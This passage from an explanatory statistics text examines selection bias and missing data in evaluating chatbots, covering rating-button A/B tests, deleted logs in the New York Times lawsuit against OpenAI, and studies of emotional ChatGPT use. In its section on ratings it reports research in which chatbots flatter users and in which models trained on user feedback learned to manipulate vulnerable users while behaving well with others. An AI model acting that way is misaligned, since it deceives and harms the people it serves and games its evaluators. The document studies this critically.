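But 80% of users have not answered, and the model estimates their opinions from the curve. About 69% of the extra people who answered the pop-up were satisfied. If the silent users were like them, the total would also be 69%, and the log contains no evidence for choosing between that figure and the model's estimate. The estimate will also be wrong if the pop-up annoys people enough to change their opinion of the chatbot.

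### Asking a random sample

A company can avoid most of this modelling by asking randomly chosen users. If 1,000 users of each version answer, the estimated difference is ten points in A's favour, plus or minus about four. This estimate is far more useful than the 74,000 voluntary ratings that two million users would supply.

Some of the users chosen will ignore the question, so selection bias can return. Suppose half of the dissatisfied users answer, along with 40% of A's satisfied users and 45% of B's. Among those who answer, 76% of A's users and 68% of B's are satisfied. Both figures are slightly too low, but the difference between them is close to the true one. The voluntary ratings were much less accurate because B's satisfied users were twice as likely to rate as A's, whereas here they are only an eighth more likely to answer. Short questions, reminders and small payments can further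 narrow such gaps in response rates.

The analyst can also use a random sample to correct the larger log. In the example, the sample shows that 80% of A's users are satisfied, and dividing 1.6% by 80% gives the missing rating probability of 2%. The analyst can then weight every voluntary rating correctly, and even study topics too rare to appear in the sample, as long as the rating probabilities are the same across topics.

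Marlin and colleagues similarly used 400 people's ratings of random songs to estimate how the chance that someone rates a song depends on how many stars they would give it. They built this into a model that predicted other users' opinions of random songs, and the average error fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71. When they let the model adjust the rating probabilities to fit ratings of songs that users had chosen to rate, much of the gain disappeared, and the model treated almost all missing ratings as two stars.

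The choice of test data could also change which model seemed best. Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, compared several models on the Yahoo! ratings. A simple model that ignored how users chose which songs to rate predicted best on the songs they had chosen. Models that accounted for that choice did better on random songs, so a company that tested only on voluntary ratings would have picked the wrong model.

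### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Even if every user had answered honestly, the April update might still have won its test, because a rating records whether someone liked a response, and people can like a response that harms them.

One of OpenAI's own measures suggests that this mattered. HH also did better on whether users came back the next day, which a company can record without asking anyone, so selective rating can't distort it. OpenAI has not published how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rated each version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether selective rating added to the problem. HH may really have been the more popular version. The backlash doesn't settle whether typical users disliked it, because people who complain on social media select themselves, just as people who press rating buttons do.

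Experiments show that people can prefer chatbot answers that benefit them less. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The study measured intentions straight after the chat, so the effect on what people later did is unknown.

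In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

More flattery doesn't always earn better ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, an "objective" version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and a strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Participants found the objective version the least satisfying and the least respectful. They did not rate the sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one, but the study had only about 50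 people per version in each of its two tasks and could have missed a modest difference. An A/B test based on such ratings would reject the most accurate version and might not detect the drop in accuracy from 59.6% to 8.7%.

Some appropriate answers also get low ratings. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and *WildReward* reports that some users gave negative feedback when a model correctly declined a sensitive request. Similarly, Anthropic found that users gave more thumbs-ups than average to potentially disempowering conversations.

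Training on ratings can concentrate harm in a small group of users, where an average will not show it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on thumbs-ups from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. In an A/B test, such a model would look normal to 98% of users and collect extra thumbs-ups from the rest.

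The remedy is to measure the harmful behaviour directly, on responses chosen without regard to who rated them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports doing this with a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This method avoids the rating button, but it depends on the responses being labelled accurately. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and it does not say whether the same grader produced both that score and the test labels. If it did, the true improvement could be smaller, for the same reason as with OpenAI's 65% figure for mental-health conversations.

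## Deleted ChatGPT conversations in New York Times v. OpenAI

A random sample avoids the bias of voluntary ratings, but it can include only records that still exist. In the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the two sides have argued at length over deleted ChatGPT conversations.

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and several other news organizations joined the suit (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, Associated Press, 2026). The publishers claim, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users. ChatGPT's logs are the obvious place to check how often this happens, but they lack the conversations that users deleted or held in Temporary Chat, a mode for chats that users don't want to keep.

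### The argument over deletion

The publishers say the deleted conversations matter most because people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall are especially likely to delete their chats. The news report *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs* quotes their claim that OpenAI destroyed "roughly 1/3 of all user conversation data" in the month after the Times sued. Outsiders can't check that share because the public court filings black out the deletion figures. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had focused on an unusual period just before New Year's Day 2024, and denied deleting anything because of the lawsuit.

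Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep everything. But in an *Order* of May 13, 2025, Wang told the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI (2025) gave three main answers in a brief of May 23. First, it said that deletion was up to users, who own their conversations, and that the company had not decided to destroy anything. Second, it raised users' privacy, since people tell ChatGPT about their income, relationships and business plans. Spark Innovations, a company that uses ChatGPT, asked to join the case to protect its trade secrets. Third, OpenAI disputed the relevance of the deleted chats. It had kept billions of chats that the publishers had not yet analyzed, and it called the idea that deleted chats were different "entirely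 speculative". It added that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant.

The argument about relevance assumes that deleted and retained chats are alike. Wang had already written in a second *Order*, of May 16, that OpenAI was implicitly making this assumption. Wang had earlier described an imaginary user who finds a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything.

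If there are many such users, the chats are missing not at random, and the retained ones understate the problem. But the retained chats could instead overstate it if most deleted chats are about things like an illness or a relative's immigration status, since those chats probably contained no news articles. OpenAI was right that the publishers' claim was speculative, but its own claim that the retained chats were representative was also speculative.

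### The sample of 20 million chats

The preservation order could save only chats that had not already been deleted. To study the surviving logs, the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million, stripped of identifying details, and the publishers accepted this as a first step. OpenAI then objected to handing over all 20 million, but Wang ordered it to do so. OpenAI (2025) appealed, arguing that disclosure on this scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case. The publishers called OpenAI's privacy objection a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026.

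The sample had further problems, according to a request for sanctions that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed in July. They say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected chats, or about 5%, because it had deleted them after they were selected, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI's first version of the sample contained more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per chat, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI handed over a version with fewer redactions in late January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

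The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history". The preservation order no longer covers new chats, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company has restored users' control over them.

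In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises the brief, in which OpenAI also says that the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. The publishers had asked the court to decide some of the issues about training without a trial. They were still waiting for a ruling at the start of November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The request for sanctions also appears to be undecided.

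### Why a large sample doesn't help

Finding 24 cases in 20 million chats gives a rate of 1.2 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.8. If the publishers had received 120 million chats with the same rate, the interval would have run from 1.0 to 1.4. For a more common behaviour, sampling error is much smaller relative to the rate. If 0.01% of retained chats show the behaviour, a sample of 20 million contains about 2,000 cases, and the interval runs from 0.0096% to 0.0104%.

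These intervals describe only the retained chats. An analyst who read every retained chat would have no sampling error but still wouldn't know what the deleted ones contained. Replacing deleted chats with retained ones doesn't solve this. It brings the sample back to 20 million, but the replacements come from the chats that users chose to keep.

The processing error may be easier to correct. The publishers say that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages. If the log records which chats used this feature, an analyst could give more weight to those that remain, as long as they resemble the ones OpenAI replaced.

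### Worst-case bounds

Let d be the share of chats that users deleted, r the rate of the behaviour among retained chats, and m the rate among deleted ones. The overall rate is

θ = (1 − d) × r + d × m.

The sample gives r, and a company can usually count its deletions, which gives d. Nothing in the retained log gives m, but m can't be below 0 or above 1. Putting in those two values gives

(1 − d) × r ≤ θ ≤ (1 − d) × r + d.

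These limits are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, who developed them around 1990. If a third of chats are gone and 0.01% of the others show the behaviour, the overall rate lies between 0.007% and about 33%. The limits are always d apart, however large the sample.

The upper limit is unrealistic because it would require every deleted conversation to contain a newspaper article, even those about household budgets or wedding vows. The lower limit is more useful because it requires no assumption about deleted chats. It can also matter when the rate is tiny. OpenAI said the publishers wanted to search more than 60 billion conversation records. If the sample is representative of those records, 1.2 cases per million would mean about 72,000 conversations with verbatim copying.

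### How different would the deleted chats have to be?

To get a narrower range, the analyst has to assume something about the deleted chats, and it is best to state the assumption as a number. Let k be how many times as likely a deleted chat is to show the behaviour as a retained one, so that m = k × r. Then

θ = r × (1 − d + d × k).

If deleted chats are at most ten times as likely as retained chats to show the behaviour, the overall rate is at most 0.01% × (2/3 + 10/3) = 0.04%. The next table shows the overall rate for other values, with the rate among retained chats still 0.01%.

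| Share deleted | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.020% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.019% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 33% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.34% | 33% |

The share of chats deleted therefore matters a great deal, and the fact that OpenAI kept tens of billions of others matters very little.

In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst chooses a rate that would change the decision and works out how large k must be to reach it. Suppose a company would withdraw a feature if more than 0.1% of chats showed the behaviour. With a third of chats deleted, k would have to exceed 28. People who know the users can then discuss whether a k above 28 is plausible, which is easier than guessing k directly.

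It may be easier still to think about how often users delete such chats. If k is 10, users deleted 83% of the chats that showed the behaviour, compared with a third of chats overall. If k is 28, they deleted 93%. In general, the share is

d × k ÷ (1 − d + d × k).

The same calculation works for the 24 cases of verbatim copying. If a third of chats were missing, the true rate could reach one in 100,000 only if users had deleted 92% of the chats with copied text, which corresponds to a k of 23. People who set out to evade a paywall might delete that many, but people who received part of an article without asking for it are less likely to. So verbatim copying was probably rare even among all chats, if the expert's search found most of the cases. The publishers say that the remaining redactions, which cover some of their own names and web domains, made searching harder. They also object to practices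 other than verbatim copying, including ChatGPT's use of articles it looks up to answer questions.

Statisticians call this kind of analysis a pattern-mixture model. It describes the outcome separately for each pattern of missing data, here retained and deleted chats, and averages the results, weighted by group size. A selection model, like the one for ratings, instead describes how the chance that a chat goes missing depends on what it contained. Converting k to a share of deleted chats turns the pattern-mixture description into a selection description.

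One advantage of the pattern-mixture form is that it can treat different kinds of missing chat differently. A person planning to evade a paywall might choose Temporary Chat before typing anything, while someone else deletes a chat by hand after seeing the answer. Suppose that 67% of chats survive, users deleted 20% by hand, and 13% were Temporary Chats. If k is 3 for the chats deleted by hand and 10 for the Temporary Chats, the overall rate is

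0.01% × (0.67 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.13 × 10) ≈ 0.026%.

Neither value of k can be confirmed from the log. Under the federal rules, if a party destroyed data to keep them from the other side, the judge may presume that the data were unfavourable to that party. This presumption decides who bears the risk of the missing evidence, but a statistician can't use it to estimate k.

### Comparing two versions

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An analyst might want to compare them with later logs to see whether the filter worked. OpenAI has said that these older logs are incomplete and unrepresentative. Even if they weren't, deleted conversations would be a problem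 for the comparison.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.02% of retained chats contain copied articles before the filter and 0.01% after it, and that users deleted a third of all chats in both periods. The filter seems to halve the rate. Under worst-case bounds, its effect could be anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 33 points. When the share deleted is the same for both versions, these bounds show the direction of the effect only if the two retained rates differ by more than

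d ÷ (1 − d).

That is 50 points if a third of chats are missing and about one point if 1% are. For a harm that affects one chat in 10,000, even the second condition cannot be met.

If we assume that k is the same in both periods, it multiplies both rates by the same factor, so the filter halves the true rate whatever k is. If k can differ between the periods but always lies between 1 and 10, the true rate is between 0.02% and 0.08% before the filter and between 0.01% and 0.04% after it. The filter might then have lowered the rate by as much as 0.07 percentage points or raised it by as much as 0.02. The direction is certain only if k is below 4 in both periods.

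Ordinary assumptions can make the whole effect disappear. In this example, the true rate per million chats is the same before and after the filter.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with copied articles | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, deleted by users | 67 | 133 |
| Of these, retained | 133 | 67 |
| Rate among the 667,000 or so retained chats | 0.02% | 0.01% |

Here, users deleted a third of the chats with copied articles before the filter and two-thirds after it. Publicity about the lawsuit could have caused this change, much as in Wang's hypothetical. If users had deleted an even larger share after the filter, the true rate would have risen while the rate in the retained logs fell. Counting deletions would not reveal the problem, because 67 extra deletions would be too few to notice among more than 300,000.

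An A/B test would remove the effect of the publicity, but the version could still influence which records exist, as with ratings. For example, if one version added a copyright warning to its answers, its users might delete more of the chats that contained articles.

### Classifying chats before deletion

The rate among deleted chats would be the most useful extra information, but someone has to measure it before the text is deleted. In May 2025, OpenAI offered the publishers two random samples, one of chats it normally keeps and one that also included chats due for deletion. The offer also involved lifting the preservation order, and the publishers rejected it.

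Comparing these two samples would have been informative but inefficient, because most chats in the second sample would also be ones that OpenAI normally keeps. Suppose each sample has a million chats, a third of those in the second were due for deletion, and k is 2. If the rate among retained chats is 0.01%, the samples would contain about 100 and 133 cases, a gap only about twice its standard error. Comparing a million retained chats with a million chats due for deletion would give about 100 and 200 cases, a gap nearly six times its standard error.

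The court did order a sampling exercise. OpenAI searched the tables where it keeps chats for about 30 days before deleting or compressing them, but the results are redacted in the publishers' public filing. The results may give a good estimate of k for that period. They can't show what users deleted in 2023, before anyone was keeping the chats, and users' habits may have changed once they knew about the lawsuit.

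To avoid such a dispute, a company could use a short-lived random holdout. It would select, say, a million chats at random as they happened, including Temporary Chats, and run a classifier on them within the 30 days. It would store the label, the model version and whether the user deleted the chat, then delete the text on the usual schedule. If the true rate were 0.04%, the holdout would contain about 400 cases and give a 95% interval from 0.036% to 0.044%, ignoring classifier errors. Early in the case, the publishers asked for a much larger and broader effort, a search of each month's logs for their articles before OpenAI deleted or compressed them. OpenAI said it had no practical way to do this, which the publishers now dispute.

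Even so, it would reduce users' privacy. Software would analyze conversations that users believed would leave no trace, and a stored label such as "suicidal" can reveal almost as much as the text if the company can link it to an account. Storing only totals for each version, with a little random noise added, would reduce that risk. People would still have to read some of the chats before deletion to check the classifier. A court could also order the company to keep a holdout longer than promised, as Wang did with the logs in 2025.

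The company would have to choose the labels in advance, because once the text is deleted, nobody can search it for a harm discovered later. Keeping the text longer would allow such a search, but the company would then hold more of what users had asked to delete.

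## Emotional use of ChatGPT in usage logs and in a randomised trial

Even a log without deletions ends when the user closes the app. If the suspected harm is that ChatGPT makes people lonelier, the outcome isn't in the log, and researchers have to ask the users. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on this question. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that combined ChatGPT's logs with user surveys, and summarises a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial itself.

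### What the logs showed

Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers to measure affective use, meaning use for emotional reasons such as seeking comfort or company. Each classifier prompts a language model to check for one sign, such as a user sharing personal problems or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name. They ran the classifiers automatically about 36 million times on more than 3 million conversations, and no person read the text. The classifiers make mistakes, so the researchers treat the results as describing broad patterns.

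The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with ChatGPT aloud. Each day, the researchers added the mode's 1,000 heaviest users to a group of power users, whom they followed for the rest of the study. A random sample of voice users served as the comparison. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

Even among power users, affective use was concentrated in a few people. Of the roughly 6,000 who chatted mainly in English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. A small number in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. If ChatGPT harms such users, that harm would hardly change an average over all users.

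The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey. For about 400 people, they could compare the answers with classifier results, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifier results at least partly reflect how people relate to ChatGPT. Neither the log nor the survey measured loneliness. One classifier flags language that suggests it, but many lonely people may never use such language with a chatbot.

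One survey question was whether ChatGPT had changed respondents' desire to interact with others. To answer accurately, they would need to know how sociable they would have been without ChatGPT, an unobserved potential outcome. Respondents were also self-selected, and the survey pop-up appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

If the heaviest users were lonelier than others, ChatGPT might have made them lonelier by replacing time with friends. Lonely people might also have turned to ChatGPT for company, which would be reverse causation, or an illness that kept people at home might have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. The log could look the same in all three cases.

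Following the same users over time helps only a little. For power users with at least 14 days of use, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but a minority rose. A rising line might mean that ChatGPT was drawing someone in or that the person was going through a divorce, and the researchers say they lacked the information to tell which. The falling lines are also ambiguous, because users joined the group on an unusually busy day. If busy days are also emotional ones, some decline afterwards is only a return to normal.

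### Voice and text

In an earlier sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers were 3 to 10 times as active in voice conversations as in text. A human-sounding voice may bring out emotion, but the difference could also come from who chooses to talk aloud. Suppose voice makes nobody more emotional, 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are emotional, and people hold 40% of these by voice but only 10% of the rest. Then 400 of 10,300 voice conversations are emotional (3.9%), compared with 600 of 89,700 text conversations (0.7%), so the rate is nearly six times as high for voice.

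The trial could separate these explanations because it randomly assigned people to text or voice. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use a specially prepared ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants had either text only, a voice with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", or a voice with instructions to be "formal, composed, and efficient". They were also randomly assigned to receive daily prompts for personal conversations (for example, about a treasured memory), receive daily prompts for practical ones (such as budgeting), or choose their own topics. An average of 109 people completed the study in each of the nine resulting conditions.

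Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that participants assigned to voice showed more emotion than those assigned to text. ChatGPT's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than with either voice. The researchers conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice, which would explain the pattern in the logs.

That is probably most of the explanation. Still, nearly 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, whereas the voice users in the logs had chosen it. Voice might increase emotional use among people who enjoy talking aloud, and averaging over all participants could hide this effect.

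### Effects of the assigned conditions

The trial measured four outcomes by questionnaire, each as an average over several questions.

| Outcome | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Before the trial |
| Socialising with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use, such as loss of control | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

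For the last two, the starting score would already include any change within the first week, so a before-and-after comparison would not show it.

Phang and colleagues report in their summary that, after adjusting for time spent using ChatGPT, participants given either voice ended the trial less lonely and less dependent than those given text. But in an October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The revised result is safer to rely on, partly because adjusting for time spent can create a false effect even in a randomised trial.

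Suppose half of the participants in each group have a loneliness score of 3, the other half have a score of 2, and ChatGPT changes nobody's score. With text, only the lonelier half chat for long, while the engaging voice keeps everyone chatting for long. Both groups average 2.5, which correctly shows no effect. But among people who chat for long, the text group averages 3 and the voice group 2.5, so the voice appears to reduce loneliness by half a point. The same selection after treatment distorted the thumbs-up shares, except that there people were selected by whether they chose to rate, and here by how long they chatted. It may have mattered in the real trial, where the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

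A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out modest effects. With about 327 people per version of ChatGPT, a comparison of two versions had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. If an engaging voice harmed one user in ten by half a standard deviation, the average would change by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the trial would probably not detect it.

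Dropout adds more uncertainty. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits met the completion requirements, which included filling in the surveys and holding at least ten conversations in the assigned mode. The smallest condition had 99 people, so dropout rates were probably similar across conditions, but different kinds of people may have left each one. For example, someone assigned the formal voice might have disliked it and quit, while a similar person assigned the engaging voice stayed. If 61% of the people in every condition are missing, the worst-case bounds on the difference in loneliness between two conditions are about 3.7 points apart, on a scale that spans only three points.

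The trial also had no group without a chatbot. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less. ChatGPT may have caused either change, but so might the time of year or answering the same questions a second time.

Phang and colleagues acknowledge that four weeks may be too short for such effects to appear and that assigned topics and voices may have made the conversations less natural. The participants were also volunteers who were paid $100 for finishing. The trial tested a version of ChatGPT from before the sycophantic update of April 2025, so its results may not apply to later models.

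### Minutes of use were not assigned

The clearest association in the trial was that participants who used ChatGPT longer were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. This association is observational, even though the data come from a randomised trial, because the researchers randomly assigned only the version of ChatGPT and the type of conversation. They asked every participant to use ChatGPT for at least 140 minutes in total, and participants chose how much more to use it. Most stayed near the minimum, while a small group used it much more.

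Let D be the minutes of use and Y the outcome. Because nobody assigned D at random, the average outcome among people who chose 500 minutes, E[Y | D = 500], may differ from the average if everyone had used ChatGPT for 500 minutes, E[Y(500)]. Estimating the effect of minutes of use therefore poses the same problem in the trial as in the logs, although the trial provides better measurements.

Those measurements allow a partial check on reverse causation. Phang and colleagues report three correlations involving socialising.

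| Pair of measurements | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Socialising at the start, and minutes of use | −0.09 |
| Minutes of use, and change in socialising | −0.217 |
| Socialising at the start, and change in socialising | −0.069 |

The first row shows that less sociable people used ChatGPT slightly more, but this doesn't explain the second row. Less sociable people tended to become more sociable during the trial, probably because a very low score often reflects an unusually bad week. Adjusting for socialising at the start therefore makes the correlation between minutes and change a little stronger, at about −0.22 to −0.23.

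The starting score can't reflect what happened during the four weeks. A participant whose partner moved out in the second week might have seen fewer people and talked to ChatGPT more, even if the first questionnaire showed nothing unusual. The association is also modest, since minutes account for only about 5% of the variation in how socialising changed (0.217²).

Some of the minutes are also wrong, because the researchers estimated time from the gaps between messages in order to treat voice and text alike. They counted a gap of up to a minute in full and any longer gap as 15 seconds, so three minutes spent reading an answer count as 15 seconds. Such random errors would usually weaken the association, but they may be larger for text than for voice.

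### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

An analyst can't adjust for a break-up that nobody recorded, but can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the whole association. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a single number for this, the E-value. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* defines it as the minimum strength of association that the confounder would need with both the suspected cause and the outcome, after adjusting for everything already measured, to explain away the result.

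The calculation uses risk ratios. Suppose a confounder is a times as common among heavy users as among light users, and makes a bad outcome b times as likely. Even if heavy use has no effect, the confounder can make heavy users appear to have a higher risk, by a factor of at most

a × b ÷ (a + b − 1).

Setting a and b both equal to E, and this limit equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR. The solution is

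E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If RR is below 1, the analyst first replaces it with 1 ÷ RR.

The trial's outcomes are scores, so they need a conversion. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*, which describes the methods of a large survey on well-being, also obtains approximate E-values for such outcomes in this way. A common rule turns a difference of d standard deviations into a risk ratio of about e^(0.91d). Going by the correlation of −0.217, two participants whose use differed by two standard deviations would differ by about 0.43 standard deviations in how their socialising changed. That gives

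RR ≈ e^(0.91 × 0.434) ≈ 1.48, and E ≈ 1.48 + √(1.48 × 0.48) ≈ 2.3.

A confounder 2.3 times as common among the heavier users would therefore have to make a decline in socialising at least 2.3 times as likely. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. For example, a confounder only 1.8 times as common among heavier users would have to make a decline nearly four times as likely.

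*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also giving an E-value for the confidence interval, naming likely confounders, and comparing the E-value with the strength of measured confounders. Here the end of the 95% interval closest to no effect has an E-value of about 2.0. Converted the same way, the correlation between sociability at the start and minutes of use is a risk ratio of only about 1.2. A hidden trait would have to be much more closely related to use than sociability was, so a slight difference in personality is unlikely to explain the result.

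The E-value doesn't show whether a strong enough confounder exists or account for how common the confounder is. Suppose 10% of heavier users and 4.3% of lighter users went through a break-up, and a break-up made a decline 2.3 times as likely. Both associations match the E-value, yet the break-ups would make heavier users' risk only about 7% higher than lighter users', whereas the observed association corresponds to 48%. A confounder of that strength could explain the whole association only if it affected every heavier user and about 43% of lighter ones. Spare time or low mood is therefore a better candidate than any single rare event, though several confounders could act together.

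A high E-value also doesn't rule out errors other than confounding. A participant whose friends were away might have chatted more as a result, in which case the fall in socialising caused the use. Dropout could also have created part of the association, for example if people who used ChatGPT a lot and remained sociable were too busy to finish the surveys. The study of well-being methods describes a high E-value as making a causal relationship more likely, but that is true only to the extent that confounding was the main alternative explanation.

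### Later trials and surveys

A 2026 trial included the comparison group that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that a team led from the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who texted another person reported less loneliness. The chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

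This is evidence against a chatbot giving lasting relief from loneliness, but it is compatible with short-term relief. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, brief chats have shown immediate benefits. The trial had about 100 students per group, so it could also have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

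Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks after the trial found that the word games were more habit-forming. Companion chatbots are therefore not necessarily more addictive than daily pastimes for the average volunteer, although a trial this small provides little evidence about the rare person who becomes very attached.

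In their trial of sycophantic answers, Cheng and colleagues did find that a chatbot's style affected users' intentions straight after a chat. This doesn't contradict the OpenAI and MIT trial, which measured loneliness and socialising after four weeks.

Longer studies tend to find that heavier users are worse off, but their participants chose how much to use a chatbot. 404 Media reports on a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated every three months for a year, that linked higher chatbot use with greater loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being. Of 1,182 people at the start, only 439 answered again about a year later. The researchers corrected for this dropout with a Heckman selection model, but that doesn't remove confounding between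 use and well-being among the people who stayed.

Unlike some other surveys, *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes) found no direct link. Among its 404 participants, all regular users of companion chatbots, chatbot use did not directly predict loneliness. The study offers no comparison with people who rarely or never use such chatbots.

None of these trials assigned people to heavy use, and doing so would be hard to justify if the researchers expected it to cause harm. They could instead randomly assign some heavy users to receive reminders to take a break. Dividing the reminder's effect on the outcome by its effect on minutes gives the effect of a minute:

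effect per minute = (Ȳ reminder − Ȳ no reminder) ÷ (D̄ reminder − D̄ no reminder).

If reminders cut average use from 30 to 26 minutes a day and raise the socialising score by 0.04 points, each one-minute cut in daily use raises the score by 0.01 points, at least among people who respond to reminders. The reminder is an instrument, like the second measurement of a noisy variable. It must affect socialising only by changing how long people use ChatGPT, so a reminder that also suggested calling a friend would not be a valid instrument. The assigned voices are not valid instruments either, because they change the conversation as well as its length.

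Detecting a difference of 0.04 points would take about 9,800 people in each group if scores have a standard deviation of 1. OpenAI has enough users for that, but Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to take part. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the researchers would still depend on participants answering the final survey.

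## Corrected logs compared with advertising experiments at Facebook

Nobody knows the true effect of heavy ChatGPT use, so an adjusted estimate from the logs can't be checked against it. In online advertising, a trained model helps decide who sees each ad, and the platform logs thousands of facts about each user. Adjusted estimates from these logs can be checked against randomised experiments on the same campaigns, which measure the ads' true effect.

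### Hiding the control group

Facebook lets advertisers run a campaign as an experiment. It randomly divides the target audience into a test group, which may see the ad, and a control group, which never sees it. Ads compete for space in automatic auctions, and when the advertiser's ad wins an auction for a control user, Facebook shows the runner-up instead. Many people in the test group also don't see the ad, because they stay off Facebook during the campaign or because other advertisers outbid the advertiser.

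Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, studied 15 such experiments. In one, for a retailer, 0.045% of the test group and 0.033% of the control group made a purchase, a difference of 0.012 percentage points. (The published rates are multiplied by a secret constant, which doesn't affect percentage changes.) Only 37% of the test group saw the ad, so it raised the purchase rate among those who did by 0.012 ÷ 0.37, or about 0.033 percentage points. Of these users, 0.079% made a purchase, and without the ad about 0.046% would have. With unrounded figures, the ad raised their purchases by 73%, a percentage advertisers call the lift.

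The researchers then ignored the control group, leaving the data an ordinary campaign would produce. Of the people in the test group who did not see the ad, 0.025% made a purchase, so the ad appeared to have a lift of about 216%. (The paper gives 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates, not the increase.) The comparison exaggerates the effect because heavy Facebook users also tend to shop more online and because Facebook directs ads to likely buyers.

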